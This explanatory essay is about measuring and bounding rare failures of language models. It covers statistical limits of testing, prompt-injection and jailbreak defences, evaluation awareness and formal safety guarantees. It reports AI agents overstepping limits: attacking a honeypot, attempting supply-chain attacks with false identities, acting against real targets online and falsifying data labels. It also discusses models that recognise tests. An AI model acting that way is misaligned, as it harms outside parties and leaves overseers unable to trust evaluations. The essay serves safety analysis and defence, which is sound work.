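### A service with a billion weekly users

For a developer, the number of failures matters as well as the chance that any one request fails. Suppose a service has a billion weekly users who each send 20 requests a week, or 20 billion in total. If one request in a million produces a failure, there are 20,000 failures a week. At one in a billion, there are still 20. To expect less than one failure a year, the developer would need a rate below about one in a trillion. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) also points out that with billions of queries, even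 a one-in-a-million failure mode is a large risk.

Most of those users are not trying to jailbreak the model. Suppose one in 10,000 is, which gives 100,000 attackers, and each makes 50 attempts a week. If one attempt in 1,000 works, they cause about 5,000 failures a week, and about 4,900 of the attackers succeed at least once. If one attempt in a million works, they cause about five failures a week. But these figures assume that the attackers work separately. If one who succeeds posts a reusable jailbreak online, the other 99,999 can copy it, and the low average rate is no longer a good predictor of the number of failures.

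These numbers are all invented, and they don't reflect how severe each failure is. The calculation still shows why a developer who plans for zero failures at this scale needs evidence about failure rates far below those a normal test measures.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not yet produced

Counting failures gives little information when nearly every test finds none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 and a query with a probability of one in a trillion will both almost certainly look safe if a tester tries them once, but the first is 100 million times more likely to produce the behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text,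 the tester can calculate its probability directly from the model, without waiting for the model to produce it.

The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The tester takes the highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and plots them on a scale where, if the theory holds, they fall on a straight line. She extends the line to the number of queries she expects after release. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the typical highest probability among $n$ queries, the line corresponds to

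$$\log\frac{1}{p_{\max}(n)} \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are numbers she fits to her sample.

Suppose the fitted $k$ is 0.1 and the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a probability of about one in 22,000, which makes the left side 10. For a million queries, the left side falls to about 5, which puts the riskiest query at about one in 150. This forecast is sensitive to the fitted $k$. It would be about one in 315 if $k$ were 0.08 and about one in 79 if $k$ were 0.12.

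Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer who has tested a million queries and expects a billion could use such a forecast. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. It works for ordinary traffic that changes slowly, and perhaps for a fixed population of attackers. It cannot account for an attacker who invents a kind of prompt that was not in the sample.

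Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event without running enough tests to see it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how likely each model was to output a particular token when given random text of a certain type, such as strings of English words or fragments of program code. The tokens they chose had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Their estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

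Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for having done so. If $P$ is the distribution of interest and $Q$ the one the tester samples from, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes a failure}]\right]$$

Suppose the school's mathematics tutor fails only on geometry problems with diagrams. If these make up one question in 10,000 and the tutor fails on one in 100 of them, its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who draws questions at random would need millions of them to estimate that rate. A tester who suspects that diagrams cause failures can test 2,000 such problems, find about 20 failures and divide the resulting rate by 10,000. If the tutor also fails on problems she didn't think to sample, her estimate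 will be too low, and she won't be able to tell from her results.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find a failing input. One records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, for each of $n$ random inputs. It splits each state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces $n^2$ artificial states, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these states that lead to the rare token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, and the estimate can be inaccurate if they don't.

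Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and importance sampling generally did better. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs and so shares the main weakness of adversarial training. If extrapolation worked well enough, a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that nobody had managed to trigger. That is a long way off, because the experiments covered only single output tokens in models with at most four layers, with inputs made of independently drawn random tokens. The method also needs a formal definition of the bad output, which is easy to write for one token but not for most kinds of forbidden help.

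Rare failures are hard to measure because they seldom appear in samples, and this also makes them hard to train away. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, so as training succeeds, fewer bad responses appear for it to correct. Zhao and colleagues add a second model that learns to propose bad responses the first model might still give, and then train the first model to make those responses less likely. In a small experiment with DistilGPT2, an old and very small model, they limited responses to two tokens so that they could calculate the total probability of offensive ones. Standard training reduced this probability quickly and then nearly stopped, while the new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average quality. However, the method searches for rare responses to prompts the developer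 already has, and these usually don't include the jailbreaks that attackers will use.

### What a test without failures proves

A developer can also start from a clean test and ask how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally rule out values of $p$ that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

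$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if $n$ attacks produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After 1,500 attacks without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.2 percent. To show that it is below one in a million, she needs three million attacks without a failure. With one failure, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and she needs about 4.7 million attacks for the same claim.

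OpenAI's documentation for Astra contains several clean results from tests of very different sizes. Some concern dots, which are Astra-based agents that work continuously, read a user's messages and act through connected tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, produced the fourth result in the table. The last column applies the formula as if all the trials were independent.

| Test | Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
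|---|---|---|
| Dots respond correctly when a permission changes during a task | 17 | 16% |
| Dots resist misleading hints about what to do next | 151 | 2.0% |
| Dots resist malicious emails that an automated attacker keeps refining | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Astra labels data honestly after reading why errors would do harm | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Astra gets no flag at the highest severity in simulated coding work | 54,218 | 0.006% |

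All five results are an observed rate of zero, but the first is compatible with a failure in every six or seven cases.

The trials are often less independent than the formula requires. The 2,638 emails came from 100 chains, in which the attacker revised each email after seeing the previous reply. If the emails in a chain tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 2,638, and the limit is about 3 percent per chain. In another test, each of 100 runs exposed the agent to 500 emails, 166 of them malicious, and none of the 16,600 attacks worked. If the attacks were independent, the limit would be 0.018 percent per email. But an agent that goes wrong early in a run might obey many of the later emails too, and 100 clean runs can't rule out this happening in one run out of 35. The same problem arises when testers produce 1,500 attacks by rewording 15 originals a hundred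 times each. If the rewording makes no difference to whether an attack works, the test has only 15 trials and the limit is 18 percent.

The result also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled, however many trials they run. In the tests of dots, the automated attacker never succeeded, but human testers who attacked the same agents found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. Another million emails from the same automated attacker might have found none of these weaknesses. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and says that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested. It launched dots while still working on known vulnerabilities, on the grounds that they took a lot of preparation to exploit and were often hard to reproduce.

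Small changes in the input can matter as much as a change of attacker. In all 20,000 honest runs in the table, the prompt explained why inaccurate data would cause harm. In 10,000 runs without that explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times (0.17 percent). This rate is more than ten times the limit that the 20,000 honest runs seem to establish, but the two results are consistent because they concern different prompts.

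### What engineers learned about ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a paper on software whose failure could kill people, such as the programs that fly an aircraft. Such software often has to meet a target of at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

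Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the long test by building several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they should fail together extremely rarely. But the engineers would have to demonstrate independence at those tiny rates, which takes as long as testing the combined system directly. The same problem arises when a developer multiplies the miss rates of two safeguard classifiers to estimate how often both will miss.

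In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record gives about the future. A simple version of their argument starts with a tester who has no opinion about $p$ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

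A system that has survived a million attacks has roughly an even chance of surviving the next million. To be 99 percent sure that the next million will produce no failure, the tester needs 99 million clean trials. Someone who expects a billion attacks during the life of a product would need 99 billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of very high reliability need strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, because testing alone can add only limited confidence.

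Developers can test language models more quickly than aircraft. If each test costs one cent, three million tests cost $30,000 and three billion cost $30 million. A large company could afford the first easily and perhaps the second. The number of trials is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli.

The other obstacles are larger. Unlike an aircraft's software, a language model has attackers, and testing cannot establish what the next attacker will send. Strictly, testing must also start over after each update to the model or its filters. A developer who updates every day would have to run all three million tests each day, or argue that the change was too small to matter. In a test of that size, an automatic judge would also raise far more false alarms than there were real failures.

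Testing can therefore support a claim of one failure in a million prompts from a fixed, well-described source, but even a larger test of the same kind would not support that claim for whatever attackers may try next year.

### Opposite results from two tests of Astra

Two tests measured whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment when a legitimate task proved too hard. Neither involved a jailbreak or an attacker. They show how much results depend on the situations sampled.

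OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. It then hid a second copy of the flag as bait, known as a honeypot, in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum reasoning effort without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of cases. When OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, Sol attacked the honeypot in 59.6 percent of cases and Astra in none.

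OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives a rate of 48 percent for Sol, apparently on the same kind of test, and zero for Astra. Whichever figure is used for Sol, the difference between the models is far too large to be chance. OpenAI also says it built no training environments to imitate this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That makes the result better evidence that the training carried over to a new situation.

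If the test found zero failures in 1,000 runs, for example, the true failure rate on these problems could still be as high as 0.3 percent. More seriously, the test covers only two planted services in one type of challenge. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a note saying that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach real systems. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. This included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. In some runs, Astra invented false identities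 to deceive the developers of an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4 percent.

The AI Security Institute reported in its own account on 28 September that Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. In the honeypot test, by contrast, Astra did far better than Sol, so a developer who had run only that test might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article for the security company Socket, that OpenAI's launch announcement included the favourable comparison but left out the independent findings, which appeared only in the longer system card.

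The wording of the instructions had a large effect, which is encouraging because any user can state more clearly what is off limits. But even a 0.4 percent rate matters for an agent that works all day. If the rate held for similar tasks, the chance of at least one such attack in 1,000 tasks would be about 98 percent. The estimate also rests on only two cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 percent.

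### When the model knows it is being tested

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Astra often noticed that the Institute's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no real system was at risk, the 12 percent figure would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside the laboratory.

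That reading may be too generous, because a model can be wrong about what is real. The AI Security Institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. The Institute also ran one of its own cybersecurity challenges 122 times across several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. Astra was not involved, so these runs don't establish what it would do, but they show that this type of behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

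Awareness can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other $(1-w)n$ trials then provide any information about its behaviour when it thinks the situation is real. After $n$ clean results, the rule of three becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{(1-w)\,n}$$

If $w$ is one half, the limit doubles. If the model recognises 99 percent of its tests, the limit is a hundred times higher, and 54,218 trials without a failure give about the same limit as 542 would if the model recognised none of them.

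For Astra, $w$ may be substantial. Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7 percent at the first setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

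Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, which started from real past tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 percent of cases, though Sol did so in just 2.8 percent. On tasks where neither model showed any awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so its improvement doesn't seem to depend on recognising the test.

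This check can detect only awareness that the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra has much more control than its predecessors over what appears in its written reasoning. When researchers told the models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. Nothing in the results suggests that Astra hides its suspicions without being told to. But if its reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is weaker evidence that it mistook the test for real work than the same omission would be for Sol.

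## Guarantees that hold when the system is restricted

A proof, unlike a test, can cover attacks that nobody has seen, but only if the developer first limits what the attacker may change or what the system can do. Researchers have proved several guarantees of this kind, and each one requires more computing power, leaves some tasks unfinished or removes some of the system's abilities.

### A certificate against added text

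Some attacks add text to a forbidden request so that a filter no longer recognises it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It needs a filter that labels texts as harmful or harmless, and a number $d$, the maximum length of added text it should withstand. The simplest version covers text added at the end of a prompt.

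1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat this until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the school's mathematics tutor has a filter that flags "Tell me the final answer". A pupil adds three words to the end, and the filter passes the longer text. With $d = 4$, and counting each word as one token, erase-and-check runs the filter on all eight words and then on the first seven, six, five and four. The first five words are the original request, so the system blocks the prompt whichever three words the pupil added. If the pupil adds five words, the procedure stops at the first six, so it never checks the original request alone and may let the prompt through.

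Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers every addition $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)]$$

Here $P$ is a harmful prompt from a collection $\mathcal{H}$, and each function equals 1 if it flags the text and 0 otherwise. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of altered prompts as the filter does of unaltered ones. The developer can measure the filter's share on unaltered prompts without collecting any attacks.

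The certificate covers only harmful prompts that the filter detects on their own. When Kumar and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 model as the filter, it detected 92 percent of 520 harmful prompts. The theorem doesn't cover the other 8 percent, which an attacker could get past the filter without adding any text. A small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 of its test prompts, but by the rule of three, a filter with that record could still miss 2.5 percent of similar prompts.

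Computation grows quickly when the attacker may add text in other places. The table gives the number of versions to check for a prompt of 50 tokens with $d = 20$.

| Where the attacker may add text | Versions to check | Growth for a prompt of $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | $d$ |
| In one block anywhere | 811 | $nd$ |
| As scattered single tokens | about 114 trillion | $n^d$ |

Even with the small classifier, checking one prompt for tokens added at scattered positions took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

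More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check independently had a one in a thousand chance of flagging a harmless text, 21 checks would block about 2 percent of harmless prompts and 811 checks about 56 percent. In practice, checks on similar texts are far from independent, and training reduces false alarms. Kumar and colleagues trained their small classifier on shortened harmless prompts as well, and it passed 98.3 percent of harmless prompts when they allowed for a block of 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt.

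### Requests that attackers rephrase

If an attacker rewrites the whole request, there is no separate adversarial text for erase-and-check to remove. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check and five other defences on six open models, using 100 publicly available jailbreaks, none of them tailored to beat erase-and-check. The attack success rate stayed exactly the same however many tokens erase-and-check removed. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover such prompts.

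Newer certificates also hold only when the attacker makes a limited number of edits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes many copies of a request, hides a random part of each, has a specially trained model judge every copy, and takes a majority vote. Its certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens, although the method's name, "certified semantic smoothing", suggests that it covers changes of wording.

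The vote resists small changes because many copies don't show the altered tokens. If the attacker alters $R$ of a request's $N$ tokens and each copy shows $k$ of them, the share of copies that show no altered token is

$$P_0 = \binom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The attacker can change the verdict on at most a share $1-P_0$ of the copies. The majority verdict therefore cannot change if its original share of the vote was above $\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-P_0)$. For a request of 50 tokens with 10 visible in each copy, the majority needs more than 70 percent of the vote if one token is altered and more than 99.6 percent if three are. With four altered tokens, it would need more than 100 percent, so no certificate is possible. Showing fewer tokens makes it possible to certify against more altered tokens, but it also makes each copy harder to judge.

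The condition printed in the paper is looser, and it is wrong as stated. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and each copy shows two of them. The printed condition would certify a unanimous vote against a change to one token. But that token appears in two of the three possible copies, so an attacker could flip both of their votes and win. The measured results don't depend on this condition. Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 percent.

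Other certificates depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, and its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack then fails with high probability. This is more realistic, but a fluent request often still works with a few typing errors. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains safeguard classifiers to give similar scores to texts that mean the same. This should make them more consistent, but training on a sample of paraphrases doesn't guarantee consistency on other paraphrases.

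None of these certificates covers free rephrasing, probably because a proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers. A program can count changed tokens, but nobody has an exact test of whether two texts are requests for the same thing.

### Separating an agent's instructions from its data

Agent developers can sometimes avoid judging what a text means. A prompt injection does harm when text from an untrusted source influences what an agent does, and developers can control that influence with ordinary software outside the model.

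The programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material and returns values but cannot call tools. The best-known system built on this idea is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), CaMeL also restricts the values that reach each tool.

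Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), works in a similar way. It gives every piece of data one label for how far to trust it and another for who may read it. Suppose a parent asks an agent to summarise the school's last three emails and send the summary to her husband.

1. The planning model sees the request and decides to read the emails, get a summary and send it to the husband.
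2. The system labels the emails untrusted and stores them. The planning model sees only a name for the stored text, such as "emails 1".
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, which inherits their labels.
4. Before anything leaves, a program checks that trusted data determined the decision to send and the choice of recipient, and that the recipient may read everything the summary draws on.

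A text based on two documents carries the restrictions of both their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora may read the other, only Ben and Carl may read the text.

If an email contains hidden instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only write a bad summary. The email's author cannot change where the summary goes. Whatever either model outputs, the program in step 4 blocks a message if untrusted data influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient, or if the recipient is not allowed to read its contents. The program does not check whether the planning model interpreted the request correctly, so that model could still pick the wrong person from among those allowed to read the summary.

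Some tasks require the planning model to learn from untrusted data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so the email's sender controls only one bit of what the planning model receives. A choice from a list of eight actions would give the sender three bits. One bit is too little to carry a new instruction, but it can still trigger an action the user didn't want.

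### How many tasks such an agent can still do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded. With the rules enforced, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. Some of the excluded attacks had changed what the agent wrote, which the rules do not forbid.

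The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The ordinary agent therefore completed half as many tasks under the rules, and FIDES recovered only a small part of the loss. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, and today's much stronger models would probably do better. But no model can recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

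CaMeL has the same problem. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that its policy checks halve the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. They also note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every flow of information, and they found gaps in that tracking. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked security theorem. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks don't refute the theorem, which limits how labelled information can flow but doesn't guarantee a perfect benchmark score.

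The simplest restriction is to remove tools. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what this achieves by comparing an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure in this sense if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything he couldn't have learned from the twin. For example, if an assistant is supposed to send the user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains those times reveals nothing the attacker couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting.

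Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted material. Withdrawing them any later leaves a gap. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the secret data, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It covers only agents with a plan fixed in advance, which excludes those whose model chooses every step as it goes.

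Restricting an agent makes it less useful. For example, an agent that loses its email tool when it opens the inbox can summarise messages but cannot answer them. The theorem does not measure this loss, and Dongol notes that the theorem would also hold for a system that blocks every action.

Even a correctly built system of this kind leaves several dangers. The summary can be false. In FIDES, an observer may learn something from the order in which the agent uses its tools, or from how long it takes. An agent with long-term memory can store an injection and act on it during a later request, so *SPA* (2026) tracks labels across requests. Most importantly for jailbreaks, FIDES treats the user's own messages as trusted, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker.

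### Removing an ability

One way to defend against malicious users is to remove the ability they want by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. No prompt can extract a fact that the model never learned and cannot work out or look up. This works much better for specific facts than for general skills. Removing every answer key from the training data of the school's tutor would not help, because a model that can teach the method can usually find the answer. Cybersecurity has the same problem, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Leaving material out also makes the model less useful to honest people who work on related subjects.

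Switching off a tool gives a firmer guarantee. An agent with no way to send email cannot send one, whatever the prompt. The guarantee covers only the actions that tool performs, so the agent can still write a harmful text for the user to send.

A third option is to keep the ability but limit who can use it, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. After the first small group of testers, it planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Limiting access is probably a weaker protection than removing the ability from the public product. OpenAI describes a single model behind several layers of safeguards, and says its published cyber results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. If the public version is the same model with stricter safeguards, someone who jailbreaks it could recover at least part of the restricted ability.

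Limited access is still useful because it makes strict filters easier to justify. A developer can block far more cybersecurity requests from the public if professional defenders can get access separately. The vetting can fail, though, if an approved user is dishonest or loses control of their account. Vetting also doesn't stop the model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI treats that as a separate danger and monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for it. When the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

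### The flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A restriction protects users only if the software enforces it. OpenAI offers an optional Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live web browsing, file downloads and agent mode. If an injected instruction has no way to send data out, it matters much less whether the model obeys it.

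In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. The flaw was in how the ChatGPT application displayed certain content, not in the model. An attacker could have used it to obtain private data through a route that Lockdown Mode was supposed to close. Check Point told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw on its own servers.

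Better training of the model would not have fixed this, and testing its refusals would not have found it. Formal proofs are vulnerable to the same problem. Dongol's theorem assumes that every tool call passes through the monitor. If one route bypasses it, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the product. Garby and colleagues found that tracking tends to fail at the boundary between the protected part of a system and the software around it. They reduce this risk by proving their theorems about the same program that runs the agent, though they still have to trust the computer and the services it connects to.

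The repair shows that, with this kind of protection, engineers can find a faulty route in an application, close it and check that it stays closed. Developers usually can't do this with a jailbreak, because retraining a model may move the weakness elsewhere.

### Proofs about effects in the world

All the guarantees so far concern texts, data or tools. Some researchers want to prove that an AI system won't cause harm in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say such a proof would need three parts:

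- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The case for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Unlike deployed language models, bridges rarely face people searching for their weak points. This difference arguably strengthens the case for proof, because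 a proof that covers every input also covers the ones an attacker would choose.

The verifier can also check each output instead of the network that produced it, so nobody has to understand the model's billions of weights. If a model writes a program for a medical device along with a proof that the dose never exceeds a limit, a small, well-tested checker can confirm the proof. The hospital can then rely on that limit even if it doesn't trust the model. Engineers already prove similar properties for aircraft controllers and robots that must avoid collisions.

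A guarantee is much harder to prove for a chat assistant, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that the assistant never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can instead prove that it follows a rule that is easier to state, but the proof covers only that rule. The school could prove that its tutor never writes the number that solves the exercise, but a pupil could still learn the answer from a hint that it is one more than 13.

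Even with a perfect definition, the proof depends on the world model. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it, what they already know and what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that the verifier has approved stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

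$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this is 99.9 percent for a thousand steps but only 37 percent for a million. A system used at large scale would need an extremely accurate model of the world, and verifying that accuracy raises the same problem as testing for very rare failures.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. That may be true, but an AI could predict the world well without anyone being able to read its predictions or use them in a proof. Their third reply is stronger. Every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets people see and challenge those assumptions.

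People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier can check that the system is safe for a range of possible human behaviour, instead of predicting what a person will do. This works well for a robot that has to stop whichever way someone steps, but badly for a chat assistant, which could say very little if its advice had to be harmless whatever the user did with it.

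## Which residual failure rates developers and regulators accept

Proofs cover only restricted systems, so a developer who releases a general-purpose assistant accepts some rate of failure, whether or not she states one. The rate she can reasonably accept depends on how often people attack the assistant and what happens when they succeed.

### From a tolerable loss to a tolerable rate

Suppose people make $n$ attempts a year to get forbidden help, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. A success leads to real harm with probability $q$, and each case of harm costs $h$. The expected harm per year is

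$$H = n\,p\,q\,h$$

Here $p$ is the residual failure rate, with all safeguards in place. If the developer wants to keep the expected harm below a limit $L$, the highest rate she can accept is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{L}{n\,q\,h}$$

The table applies this to the school's mathematics tutor and to a model that could help someone attack a power grid. All the numbers are invented.

| | Tutor gives away an answer | Model helps attack a power grid |
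|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year ($n$) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a success leads to harm ($q$) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of each case of harm ($h$) | $2 of extra teaching | $10 billion |
| Tolerable expected harm per year ($L$) | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate ($p_{\max}$) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The grid model's target is a thousand times stricter because a single attack causes so much loss, even though the model faces a hundredth as many attempts, each success is much less likely to do harm, and its developer tolerates a hundred times as much expected loss.

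The grid model and the tutor need different failure-rate targets. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the grid model would give forbidden help 100 times a year, leading to about one attack a decade and an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Holding the tutor to 1 in 100,000 would prevent less than $10,000 of harm a year and would probably make it refuse more of its pupils' questions.

A developer who can't reach her target failure rate can try to reduce the other factors. If identity checks cut attempts on the grid model from 10,000 a year to 100, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough. But she has to guess some of the factors. Nobody has good data on how often a successful jailbreak leads to an attack on a power grid, and if the true chance is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the acceptable failure rate is a hundred times lower.

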